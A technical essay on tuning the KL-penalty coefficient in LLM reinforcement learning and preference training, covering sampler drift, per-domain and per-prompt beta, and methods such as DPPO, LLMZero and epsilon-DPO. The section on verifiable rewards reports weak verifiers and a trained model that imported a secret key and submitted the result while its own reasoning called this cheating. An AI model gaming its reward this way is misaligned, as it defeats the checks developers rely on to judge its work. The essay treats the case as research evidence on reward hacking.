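The policy that generates the responses and the policy being trained start out the same but diverge. A developer may use one batch of responses for several updates, and in asynchronous training the sampler keeps generating responses while the policy is being updated. Even with identical weights, the sampling and training engines round numbers differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

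Drift from the reference model builds up over the whole run and measures how much training has changed the model. Drift from the sampler resets whenever the sampler receives new weights, so a policy can be hundreds of nats from its reference model and almost identical to its sampler. Drift from the sampler matters because the algorithm learns from the sampler's responses as though the current policy had generated them, and this approximation gets worse as the policy moves away from the sampler.

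PPO and GRPO limit this second drift using a ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the token stops pushing the policy further in that direction. *DAPO* points out that this rule holds back unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28.

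Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method in the Tmax recipe, replaces the ratio with binary total variation. This measure treats each position as a choice between the sampled token and everything else, so the distance is the difference between the token's two probabilities. If the difference exceeds a limit, which Ivison and colleagues set at 0.1, DPPO masks the token, so it contributes nothing to the update. The table compares the two rules on a rare token that training is making more likely and a common one that it is making less likely.

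| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Difference | Ratio rule (0.8 to 1.2) | DPPO (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.00 | 0.01 | stops the token | keeps it |
| 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.15 | keeps the token | masks it |

The change in the rare token's probability triggers the ratio rule, although the policy as a whole has barely changed, while a shift of 15 percentage points in the common token's probability does not. Lambert describes IcePop, which GLM-5 uses, and Kimi's limit on the log ratio as serving the same purpose by masking tokens.

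Long tool-using runs made this drift the more pressing problem. Lambert names three causes: attempts with more than 20 turns, responses that the sampler begins under one set of weights and finishes under another, and the mismatch between engines. Small errors also compound with length. If the engines disagree by 0.001 in log-probability on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a whole response differ by a factor of about 1.6 after 500 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. The Tmax pilot runs were stable with fewer than 5 turns and became less stable after 10. Training collapsed less with DPPO than with GRPO, and computing the model's last layer at higher precision reduced the mismatch, but neither made long runs reliable.

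Anchoring to the sampler instead of the reference model still leaves open how strong the penalty should be. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares a plain KL penalty towards the sampler with DRPO, a method that scales each token's penalty by how far its response scored above or below expectation. DRPO did better in all six experiments.

The two kinds of drift are also connected. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters to reason, and tested the KL penalty on the smaller one. Without the penalty, the gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities kept growing, the output lost its randomness and the reward crashed. The penalty prevented all three problems. So an anchor to the reference model can also keep the policy close to its sampler. That may be why the small penalty softened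 the collapse in the Tmax runs, and it suggests that a more direct remedy could provide some of the anchor's benefit. In a separate test by Tang and colleagues, training with the standard ratio collapsed within about 800 steps, and IcePop delayed the collapse to about 2,700. Training stayed stable when they computed the ratio from the training engine's current probability and the inference engine's original one.

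### Base models, tuned models and resets

ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, keeps a penalty and periodically resets the reference model, as DeepSeek-R1 does. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises ProRL's argument that removing the penalty typically works for base models that have not had extensive supervised fine-tuning, but that the penalty is otherwise crucial for stable training. This is plausible because a tuned model already has behaviour worth preserving, while most of a base model's behaviour has to change anyway.

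Liu and colleagues compare ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model with one trained using GRPO without a penalty. On six mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's model averages 58.7 and the GRPO model 53.5, up from 46.8 for the tuned model they both started from. But the two runs also differed in their data and amount of training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the penalty and the resets. Liu and colleagues' own method, which penalises only the tokens the model is fairly sure of, provides a cleaner test. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a coefficient of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005. Without the penalty, the model's text became repetitive.

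If ProRL's argument were right in general, base models would do better without the penalty and tuned models would do better with it, but the results do not follow this pattern.

| Experiment | Starting model | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | base, 7B | no penalty |
| Tang and colleagues | base, 104B | penalty |
| Hu and colleagues | tuned, Llama 3.1 | no penalty |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | tuned, 7B | no penalty |
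| Ivison and colleagues | tuned, 9B | no penalty, but worse collapse |
| Liu and colleagues | tuned, 1.5B | penalty |

The rest of the algorithm probably explains some of the pattern. Hu and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch of responses, which leaves little room for drift from the sampler. Tang and colleagues split each batch into as many as 16 updates and let a token's ratio reach 5 before limiting it, to amplify reasoning steps that the base model rarely took. Of the four algorithms they compared, the three that learned fastest were also the least stable, in the same order. Training this aggressively requires some safeguard against instability, and the recipes that set β to zero use safeguards other than the penalty, such as clipping, masking or a cap on gradients. None of these limits the total distance from the starting model, though, because many small steps can add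 up to a large change.

The apparent effect of removing the penalty can also depend on how long the runs are compared. In *APO* (2025), on models that reason about images, the run without a penalty was ahead at most steps but later declined, while the run with the penalty kept improving. A team that stopped early would have concluded that the penalty only does harm. The run without the penalty also did worse on general benchmarks, which raises the separate issue of forgetting. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without a penalty easily collapsed and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. It suggests the reason is that spatial reasoning may be a special case.

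Resetting the reference model helps reconcile the results. In the second stage, the Skywork team measured drift from a model that the policy had already moved away from in the first, so the penalty worked against earlier progress. If they had replaced the reference with the current policy at the end of the first stage, the penalty would have been zero at the start of the second. Tang and colleagues reset the reference every 400 steps and use a penalty coefficient of 0.0001. With regular resets, the penalty slows the policy's movement within each interval but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move. In that respect, it is more like a limit on drift from the sampler than a fixed anchor, so keeping the penalty this way is closer to dropping it than it might appear.

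### Is zero a rule for every task?

Most arguments for removing the penalty are conditional. *DAPO* contrasts long reasoning with preference training and drops the penalty for long reasoning. In *Q&A 3*, a viewer suggests that the penalty is omitted because verifiable rewards carry a lower risk of over-optimisation, and Lambert broadly agrees. Anyone who accepts this reasoning already accepts that the strength should depend on the task, with zero for one kind of reward and more than zero for the other. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model goes further and describes different strengths for different domains.

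Rewards described as "verifiable" also differ in how hard they are to fool. Hu and colleagues gave a reward only for a matching final answer and excluded problems that were hard to check, such as proofs, so they expected little room for exploitation. The Tmax tasks used verifier scripts written by a language model. When the team had another model review about 14,600 of these tasks, the review rated 76% of the verifiers too weak to ensure a correct solution and found that 11% of the tasks gave away the answer in the starting files. The team repaired most of the faulty tasks, but a light check of the trained model still found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model imported a secret key that it was supposed to work out, and submitted the result even though its own reasoning described this as cheating. Both attempts failed the benchmark's checks and scored zero in the evaluation. But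 if the argument for removing the penalty is that the reward is hard to fool, it applies more strongly to a mathematics problem with a single number as its answer than to a terminal task with a hastily written script.

Tang and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty while the kind of task stayed the same. They used the penalty while the base model was learning to reason, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the best of the resulting solutions, which also shrank the gap between the engines. When they continued reinforcement learning without the penalty, the score on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% to 92.5%. All the benchmarks were in mathematics, so setting the strength by subject would have given both stages of reinforcement learning the same strength, which would have been wrong for one of them.

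## The case for setting the strength by domain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's open models, reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance. If so, a model trained with a single β will perform worse than it could in at least one domain. But the report covers this in only two sentences, so the case for setting β by domain depends heavily on support from other work.

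### DeepSeek's mixed training stage

DeepSeek used GRPO to train the model on reasoning, agent tasks (in which the model uses tools over many steps) and human alignment in a single reinforcement learning stage that ran for thousands of steps. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward combined a rule-based check of the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a generative reward model (a language model that acts as a judge) scored each response against a rubric specific to the prompt.

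DeepSeek's passage on KL strength gives no coefficient for any domain. It names only mathematics, so readers do not learn which domains needed a stronger penalty. The training objective contains a single β with no index for the domain. DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pre-training budget, so the team has more experience with this kind of training than most. But the passage includes no ablation, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

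Differences in reward scale could also explain the finding. DeepSeek's formula subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so any difference in scale between a rule-based check and a rubric score carries over into the update. Under the earlier rule β_i = β · a · c / t, two domains can need different coefficients just because a point of reward is worth less in one of them.

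### Published values for a mixed run

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) publishes the KL coefficients for a ByteDance model that handles images and text. Each training batch mixed general and verifiable prompts. A reward model scored responses to the general prompts, and a verifier checked responses to the verifiable ones. The KL coefficient was 0.00001 on general prompts, to limit reward hacking, and 0 on verifiable prompts, to allow more exploration. *StructVRM* (2025) gives the same values and reasons. It also lists identical learning rates, so it looks more like a reuse of the recipe than independent support.

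Both values are very small. In the earlier example of a long response that drifts 400 nats from the reference model, a coefficient of 0.00001 subtracts only 0.004 points from the reward. Unless the rewards are on an unusually small scale, this recipe applies almost no penalty in any domain.

Teams also differ in which kind of prompt gets the stronger penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a KL coefficient of 0.001 in verifiable domains and no KL term in its main runs on non-verifiable ones. Its rewards depend on the probability the model assigns to a known answer, not on a learned judge, which may be why the team saw less need for a penalty in the non-verifiable domains.

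### Preferences of test sets and of training tasks

Park, Jiang and colleagues (*TAROT*, 2026) used GRPO to train models to write Python, on about 15,000 problems with tests at four levels of difficulty. They tried anchor strengths (β) of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and tested the models on several programming benchmarks. The smallest value did best on HumanEval, a set of short functions to complete, and on its extended version, HumanEval+. The middle value did best on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and on competition problems from CodeForces. Park and colleagues conclude that the best strength depends on the task.

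However, every model in this comparison trained on the same problems, so the experiment has several tests but only one training task. A developer can't set a separate β for HumanEval, because no training prompt belongs to it. They have to pick one β for all the Python problems, even though some benchmark scores would be higher with another. To show that training tasks need different settings, someone would have to train on each task at several values of β and compare the best values. In a run that mixes domains, they would change one domain's β at a time and hold the others fixed.

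In *TAROT*, the best values for settings unrelated to the anchor also differed between benchmarks. HumanEval scores were highest with a sampling temperature of 1.0 during training, and MBPP scores with 0.7. When the test-time limit on response length rose above 4,096 tokens, HumanEval scores generally fell, while MBPP scores improved.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 85% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. MBPP scores can vary even more. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained with β fixed at 0.01, scored anywhere from 28.0% to 55.2%, depending on which levels of test it trained on and in what order.

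*Translation with Thought* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement within a single task. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate at six values of β, from 0 to 0.05, and scored the translations with three automatic metrics. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, was highest at 0.005. COMET and KIWI, which use neural networks to estimate quality, were highest at 0.001 and 0.01 respectively. All three metrics scored the same translations, so differences between training tasks can't explain why the best β varied. The average of the three metrics varied by less than half a point across the six values.

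### An agent that resets β as training proceeds

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the experiment that the question needs, because it trained on four tasks separately. The tasks were ChemCoTBench (19 kinds of chemistry problem), PaperSearchQA (biomedical questions with short answers), SSMR-Bench (multiple-choice questions on music theory) and WildSci (multiple-choice questions from many sciences). Each had 5,000 training examples. The main model was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

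Their system, LLMZero, divides training into phases:

1. After a phase, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 reads the curves for reward, KL divergence, gradient size and other measures, and diagnoses any problem.
2. The agent proposes new settings and picks a saved checkpoint to continue from, which need not be the latest one.
3. While the new phase runs, another agent compares it with the best run so far every 15 minutes and stops it if it has no realistic chance of winning. This ended 62% of the runs early.
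4. A tree search decides which checkpoint to build on next, for up to 16 rounds. The result is the chain of phases with the highest validation score.

The agent changed the KL coefficient in 12 of the 13 transitions between phases in the four winning chains, as often as it changed the learning rate.

| Task | KL coefficient in each phase | Untrained model | Fixed recipe | Random search | LLMZero |
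|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.003, 0.005 | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.002 | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 82.2 |
| Science | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.002 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 58.5 |

The last four columns give test scores in percent. The team had tuned the fixed recipe on other tasks. Random search is the best of eight runs with randomly drawn settings, chosen on validation data. LLMZero also beat a grid search by a relative 6% to 15%.

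The agent adjusted the KL coefficient differently on each task. In chemistry, the KL loss rose sixteenfold and responses grew from about 1,630 to 2,280 tokens, but the validation score did not improve, so the agent raised the coefficient fivefold. On the biomedical questions, it raised the coefficient in every phase, at first because the updates looked noisy. In music theory, it doubled the coefficient and made several other cautious changes, and the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then reversed most of these changes, and the score rose to 83.0%.

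On the science questions, the agent doubled the learning rate and the divergence rose. It raised the KL coefficient in response, the output lost much of its variety, and the agent lowered the coefficient again. The test score peaked at 59.3% before this correction and finished at 58.5%.

### What LLMZero cannot separate

Every time the agent changed the KL coefficient, it also changed the learning rate, and it nearly always changed the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, so none of these changes isolates the coefficient's effect. The number of changes doesn't measure that effect either, because the agent decided for itself what to adjust. The team instructed the agent to raise the coefficient only when a spike in KL coincided with a collapse in reward, but it raised the coefficient in other situations too.

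The comparison runs also never used a constant penalty coefficient above 0.001. Grid search kept the coefficient at 0.001 and varied only the learning rate and the size of the trainable adapter, while random search drew coefficients between 0.00001 and 0.001. All four of LLMZero's chains ended with coefficients above 0.001. A constant 0.002 or 0.005 might have produced some of the same gain.

Fang and colleagues also applied the music theory schedule, unchanged, to the other three tasks. It scored 41.3% in chemistry, against 40.5% for the schedule tailored to chemistry, and 58.3% on the science questions, against 58.5%. Neither difference means much, because the standard error with 500 test questions is about 2 points. Tailoring the schedule clearly mattered only on the biomedical questions, where the music theory schedule scored 36.2%, against 42.6% for the tailored one, and did worse than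 even the fixed recipe.

Another schedule kept the coefficient β at 0.001 and only increased the response length and the number of samples per prompt. It reached 58.4% on the science questions, so varying β seems not to have helped there. In chemistry it reached only 36.6%, nearly 5 points less than the music theory schedule. Varying the settings helped in chemistry, but the gain could have come from the learning rate or temperature as easily as from β.

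The most direct hint about β comes from a side experiment on music theory with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A search that started from a deliberately poor β of 0.01 reached 56.1%, against 61.5% for the standard search, and the agent spent several rounds lowering it. Yet the best biomedical schedule ended at 0.01. The two results come from models of different sizes and different points in training, so they are only suggestive.

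### Separate coefficients in one run

The most direct way to vary the strength is to label each prompt in a mixed run with its domain and multiply its KL term by that domain's β. Seed1.5-VL was trained this way, with two labels. All domains still train the same weights, so learning under a weak penalty on mathematics prompts may also change how the model converses. The penalty on conversation prompts limits that change only to the extent that it affects responses to those prompts.

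With separate coefficients, the global limit from the argument for one β still applies, but to a weighted average distance. Suppose β is 0.01 for conversation and 0.001 for mathematics, and a point of reward has the same value in both. The best policy is then the same as under a limit that counts a nat on a mathematics prompt one-tenth as much as a nat on a conversation prompt. If β is 0 for mathematics, the limit doesn't restrict how far the policy can move on mathematics prompts.

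### Domains in sequence

A developer can instead train on one domain after another and choose new settings, including β, at each stage. *Nemotron-Cascade* starts with human preferences, then moves to instruction following, mathematics, code and finally software engineering. It uses a β of zero at every stage, even the preference stage, where a 72-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores.

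They dealt with differences between domains by changing the data and rewards instead. For example, they removed mathematics prompts from the preference stage because a reward model is less reliable than a verifier on mathematics. In early experiments, leaving those prompts in lowered the score on AIME 2025 by 2%.

When training has several stages, the final policy's divergence from the original model can exceed the sum of the limits on each stage. Suppose one stage raises the probability of some kind of response from 1% to 10%, the next raises it from 10% to 50%, and the developer resets the reference model in between. The KL divergence is 0.14 nats in the first stage and 0.51 in the second, a total of 0.65, but the final policy is 1.61 nats from the original model. Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this problem, but the penalty then works against the changes made in earlier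 stages, as it did in the Skywork runs.

The settings for a sequence may also need revising with each new model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the best order of stages depends on the model's behaviour. The team had to change the order after improving its fine-tuning data. The team also trains several domains together where they do not conflict.

### Specialists that teach one model

The remaining option is to train a separate specialist for each domain and combine them afterwards. Before its mixed stage, DeepSeek-V3.2 trained specialists from the same base checkpoint in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search, writing and general questions. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. A model trained on this data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and the mixed stage eliminated this difference.

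*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, uses on-policy distillation instead. The student model writes a response, and the specialist for that domain supplies feedback on every token. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, calls this the emerging approach in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it to replace the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely. More than ten specialists teach one student, which minimises

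Σ w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π_i is the specialist for domain i and w_i is its weight. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) merges twelve specialists with the distance to the teachers as the whole objective. *Motif 3* (2026), which merges seven, likewise omits both the reward and the KL term towards the reference model.

Specialists make it easier to tune β one domain at a time, because they do not share weights during reinforcement learning.

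The merge does not erase the specialists' anchors, even when its objective contains no reference model. Suppose specialist i has reached the ideal policy for its reward r_i and coefficient β_i, which is π_ref · exp(r_i/β_i)/Z. Putting that policy into the distance gives

KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r_i]/β_i + constant

Multiplying by −β_i turns this into E[r_i] − β_i · KL(π ‖ π_ref), apart from the constant. Minimising the distance to the specialist is therefore the same as maximising the original objective with the specialist's own β. A specialist with a small β also has more influence on the student, because the merge multiplies each point of its reward by w_i/β_i. With equal w_i, a point counts ten times as much at β = 0.001 as at β = 0.01.

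Real specialists don't fully reach the ideal policy, so this holds only approximately. It does not hold at all for a specialist trained with β at zero, and how far that specialist has moved depends on when the developer stopped training it. Either way, the specialists largely determine how far the merged model is from the base model in each domain, and no term in the merge limits the average.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the developer still has to decide which teacher is relevant to a prompt, how much weight it gets and what to do when domains conflict. All three decisions depend on the boundaries between domains being drawn correctly.

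### Is a domain the right unit?

The objection to setting β by domain is that prompts within a domain can differ in the properties that should determine β, such as the source of the reward. Mathematics includes both problems with a single numerical answer and proofs, and DeepSeek added a separate data set and reward method for proofs when it trained a variant of V3.2. In instruction following, *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a rule-based verifier would give full marks to a badly written summary if it stayed under 300 words. For some of its models, the team therefore added a reward model's score whenever a response passed the verifier. The combined reward is part check and part judgement, so it fits neither of the two labels in Seed1.5-VL.

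The starting pass rate varies at least as much. The untrained model's average scores on LLMZero's four tasks ranged from 17% to 54%. Within chemistry, its scores ranged from 0% to 76% across different kinds of problem. Training raised the score on reagent and catalyst problems from 11.5% to 90.2%, while nine other kinds stayed at 0% under every method. When every response to a prompt fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so only the KL term moves the policy, and a larger β can only pull it back towards the reference model. On the reagent problems, that pull competes with a strong reward.

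The model's ability matters too. Park and colleagues found that weaker models learned best from easy tests and stronger models from hard ones. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model got worse on most benchmarks under most of the schedules they tried. They did not test whether the best β also depends on the model's ability. If it does, the coefficient for each domain would need retuning for every new model.

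Domain labels are few and exist before training starts, whereas a pass rate has to be estimated and changes as the model learns. The domain also often determines the reward function, so its label can stand in for the source of the reward. Where it doesn't, a developer can label prompts by reward source directly, as the Seed1.5-VL team did. Neither kind of label reflects how hard a prompt is for the current model, and adjusting for that would require a separate coefficient for each prompt.

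## The case for setting the strength by example or by token

Several methods set β for each batch, preference pair, prompt or token based on the model's own behaviour, usually some measure of how confident the policy already is. Such a rule could adjust β to difficulty without any labels. But the signals are noisy, every rule adds its own settings, and a better constant β might work just as well.

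### Why DPO allows a β for each prompt

If β depends on the prompt x, the reward in DPO's derivation becomes

r(x, y) = β(x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β(x) · log Z(x)

The second term is still the same for every response to x, so it cancels just as it does with a constant β. This leaves the usual DPO loss with β(x) in place of β, and its target is still the optimal policy for a penalty of strength β(x) on each prompt.

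If β depends on the pair of responses, the term still cancels, because both responses in a pair share the same β. But different pairs can impose contradictory requirements. Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.1 for the pairs A–B and B–C but 0.2 for A–C. The first two pairs each require their log-ratios to be 10 apart, which puts A and C 20 apart, but the third pair requires A and C to be 10 apart. No policy can satisfy all three, so training produces a compromise that is no longer the solution to any objective of the form "reward minus a penalty on this prompt".

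A data set with only one pair per prompt avoids this contradiction, unless β also depends on which response people preferred, as it does in both methods below.

### β-DPO and its batch rule

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for varying β. Wu and colleagues trained small open models called Pythia on about 170,000 dialogues in which people had chosen between two assistant responses. In a second version of the data, they replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia model, which widened the gap in quality. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the ones people had preferred. On the original, closely matched pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the wide-gap pairs, a larger β helped. Wu and colleagues think that close pairs are informative enough to justify large updates,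 whereas a small β on wide-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

Their rule measures the gap by the margin, which is β₀ times the difference between the two log-ratios. This is how much more reward the policy implicitly assigns to the better response. Each batch then gets

β = [ 1 + α · (mean margin − M₀) ] · β₀

where β₀ is the base value, normally 0.1, α sets how strongly β reacts, and M₀ is a running average of the margin over recent batches. With α = 0.6, a batch whose mean margin is half a point above M₀ gets a β of 0.13, and one that is half a point below gets 0.07. DPO computes the margins anyway, so the rule costs almost nothing to run.

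The method also filters the data by weighting each pair with a normal curve centred on M₀ and sampling 80% of the batch according to those weights. Pairs with extreme margins are therefore the most likely to be left out. A very large margin suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one may mean that the label is wrong.

The table gives win rates in percent on the dialogue data.

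| Model | DPO | Changing β only | Changing β and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 26.2 | 27.2 | 30.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.8 | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.5 | 55.2 | 57.1 |

Changing β alone produced at most a quarter of the gain for the two smaller models and about two thirds for the largest. With the filter alone, the smallest model reached 29.0% and the largest 53.4%. On summaries of Reddit posts, only the full method stayed above 50% at every sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output most varied, it scored 54% while DPO fell to 25%. Wu and colleagues report that the filter helped especially on this task, probably because the data are noisier, so the 29-point difference does not measure what β contributed.

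Setting β for each batch is also much coarser than setting it for each example. Shuffled batches all contain much the same mixture of examples, so their mean margins vary little. If the margins of single examples had a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), the mean over a batch of 64 would have a standard deviation of 0.25, and with α = 0.6, β would typically differ from its base value by about 15%. Close pairs and wide-gap pairs in the same batch share one β, although the motivating experiment suggests that they need different ones.

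Wu and colleagues also tried the same rule on each pair, and it did worse than a constant β. When 40% of the data were wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with ordinary DPO, 34.9% with a β per batch and 16.8% with a β per pair. They blame outliers, whose β becomes extreme. With α = 0.6, the formula gives a negative β to any pair whose margin is more than 1.7 points below M₀. Unless the code sets a floor, training on that pair then favours the worse response.

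The per-pair rule also breaks the probability model behind DPO. The loss treats σ(β · difference in log-ratios) as the chance that people prefer one response to the other. Suppose M₀ is 0, α is 0.6, and the margin is 1 if people chose A and −1 if they chose B. The rule then multiplies the base β by 1.6 if people chose A and by 0.4 if they chose B. The implied chances are 83% that A wins and 40% that B wins, which add up to 123% instead of 100%.

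### A larger β also pushes harder

Wu and colleagues also applied the batch rule to SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, the rule raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate, corrected for response length, from 44.4% to 46.0% with SimPO and from 40.4% to 43.4% with DPO. β can't be an anchor in SimPO, so at least some of the benefit must come from another effect of β.

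β also affects the size of the update. If d is the difference between the two log-ratios, the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is proportional to β · σ(−β·d). At the start of training d is 0, and doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles this factor from 0.05 to 0.1. Once d reaches 30, the factor is 0.0047 with β = 0.1 and 0.0005 with β = 0.2. A larger β thus makes the policy learn a pair faster at first and stop sooner. A rule that changes β by pair changes both how far the policy should move and how strongly the pair affects the updates along the way, and a better benchmark score can't show which of the two mattered.

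### ε-DPO and its test for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* introduces ε-DPO, which does set β for each pair. It works in four steps:

1. Take two values close to the current one, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small constant.
2. Estimate the policy that training would have produced with each value. The log-ratios of the ideal policy are proportional to 1/β, so the code moves the policy's token scores slightly further from the reference model's for the lower β and slightly closer for the higher one.
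3. Compute the log-likelihood ratio, log [ π(better) / π(worse) ], under all three policies. If it rises steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If it rises steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays as it is.
4. Use the average β over the batch as the starting value for the next step.

DPO already computes the scores of both models, so no extra passes through either are necessary.

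If the estimate in step 2 were exact for whole responses, the estimated ratio would be γ + λ(z − γ), where z is the policy's log-likelihood ratio, γ is the reference model's, and λ is 1 + ε for the lower β and 1 − ε for the higher one. As β increases, this ratio steadily falls if z is larger than γ, meaning the margin is positive, and steadily rises if z is smaller. So the test would lower β on every pair that the policy separates better than the reference model does, and raise β on every pair that the policy separates worse. The actual code rescales the probabilities at every token, which makes the test less predictable, but the tendency remains. In the paper's measurements, pairs that qualified for a higher β had smaller margins on average.

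This is the opposite of β-DPO, which raises β when margins are large. The paper acknowledges the conflict and argues that margins don't always reflect the quality of a pair. It also argues that confusing pairs need a higher β because it strengthens their gradient, but that reasoning concerns how much each pair influences training, not how far the model should move from the reference model.

The table gives win rates in percent, after training on preferences that GPT-4 had supplied.

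| Model and benchmark | DPO | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 37.9 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 35.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B, AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 24.9 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B, Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 17.2 |

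On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the Llama model stayed at 8.0 and the Mistral model rose from 7.6 to 7.8. For β-DPO, the paper uses figures from Wu and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. Their 43.4% on the first row would put β-DPO about halfway between DPO and ε-DPO.

Comparing results between the two papers is risky. Both follow the same published set-up for Mistral-Instruct, yet ordinary DPO scores 26.8% in one and 21.0% in the other. That 5.8-point difference is more than twice the 2.6 points that β-DPO gained on the same model and benchmark.

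ε-DPO has no data filter, so its whole gain comes from β in some sense. But the rule does two things. It gives pairs in the same batch slightly different values, and through the fourth step it lets the common value drift. With ε = 0.01 (chosen for illustration), the highest and lowest β in a batch differ by only 2%. The drift can be much larger. If 60% of pairs get the lower value and 40% the higher one, the common β shrinks by about 0.2% per step and falls by more than half in 400 steps. A plain schedule that lowers one shared β over time might capture a good part of the gain, and the main comparisons in the paper don't rule this out.

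They do test ε-DPO against DPO with other constants, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same dialogue data as Wu and colleagues. With starting β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the best ε-DPO run beat the best DPO run. ε-DPO also reached a given win rate with less KL divergence than a method that keeps updating the reference model. The evidence is limited because a reward model judged the responses and the test covered only four values, but it is better than a comparison with a single default β.

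### Success in k tries as a β for each prompt

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a varying β can follow from what the developer wants to achieve. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, consider a developer who cares whether at least one of k responses passes. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p, the chance of this is

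1 − (1 − p)^k

If a policy passes a single try with probability p, a small increase in p raises the chance that at least one of k independent tries passes by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 4, this factor is nearly 4 when the policy almost always fails, because the chances of success on each try nearly add up. It is almost zero when the policy nearly always passes, because four tries already make at least one success practically certain.

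Matrenok and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective, with an ordinary KL penalty of strength β, is also the best policy for ordinary single-try training in which each prompt has its own strength:

β_eff = β / [ k · (1 − p*)^(k−1) ]

Here p* is the pass rate under the best policy. It appears on both sides of the equation, but for any starting pass rate between 0 and 1, exactly one value of p* solves it, and a computer can find that value quickly.

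The next table shows this for k = 4 and β = 0.1. The last column gives the starting pass rate from which the ideal policy would reach each p*.

| Pass rate under the ideal policy (p*) | Factor k(1 − p*)^(k−1) | Effective β | Starting pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.92 | 0.034 | about 2 in 100 trillion |
| 37% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.39 | 10% |
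| 90% | 0.004 | 25 | 89.6% |

A prompt that ends at 90% has an anchor more than 700 times as strong as one that ends at 10%, and its success rate hardly moves, from 89.6% to 90%. But the first row describes a prompt that the reference model would in practice never solve. Among prompts with a realistic chance of success, the effective β is always above 0.1. So at the same base β, switching from one try to four strengthens the anchor on nearly every prompt, especially the easy ones. A prompt that starts at 10% would reach 99.96% with k = 1 but only 60% with k = 4. To learn more on hard prompts, the developer also has to lower the base β. Matrenok and colleagues did this in their DPO runs, searching between 0.0001 and 0.0005 for k = 2 and between 0.01 and 0.05 for ordinary DPO.

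This result fits the argument for a single β, even though the coefficients differ between prompts. In the formula β_i = β · a · c / t, a is the number of points of score that equal one unit of value. If value means success in k tries, a is 1/[k(1 − p*)^(k−1)], and the formula gives the same β_eff. The exchange rate between value and drift is the same for all prompts, and the coefficients differ because a point of pass rate is worth more on a hard prompt. A developer whose users see only one response doesn't have this reason to vary β.

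### How well the prompt-level rule works

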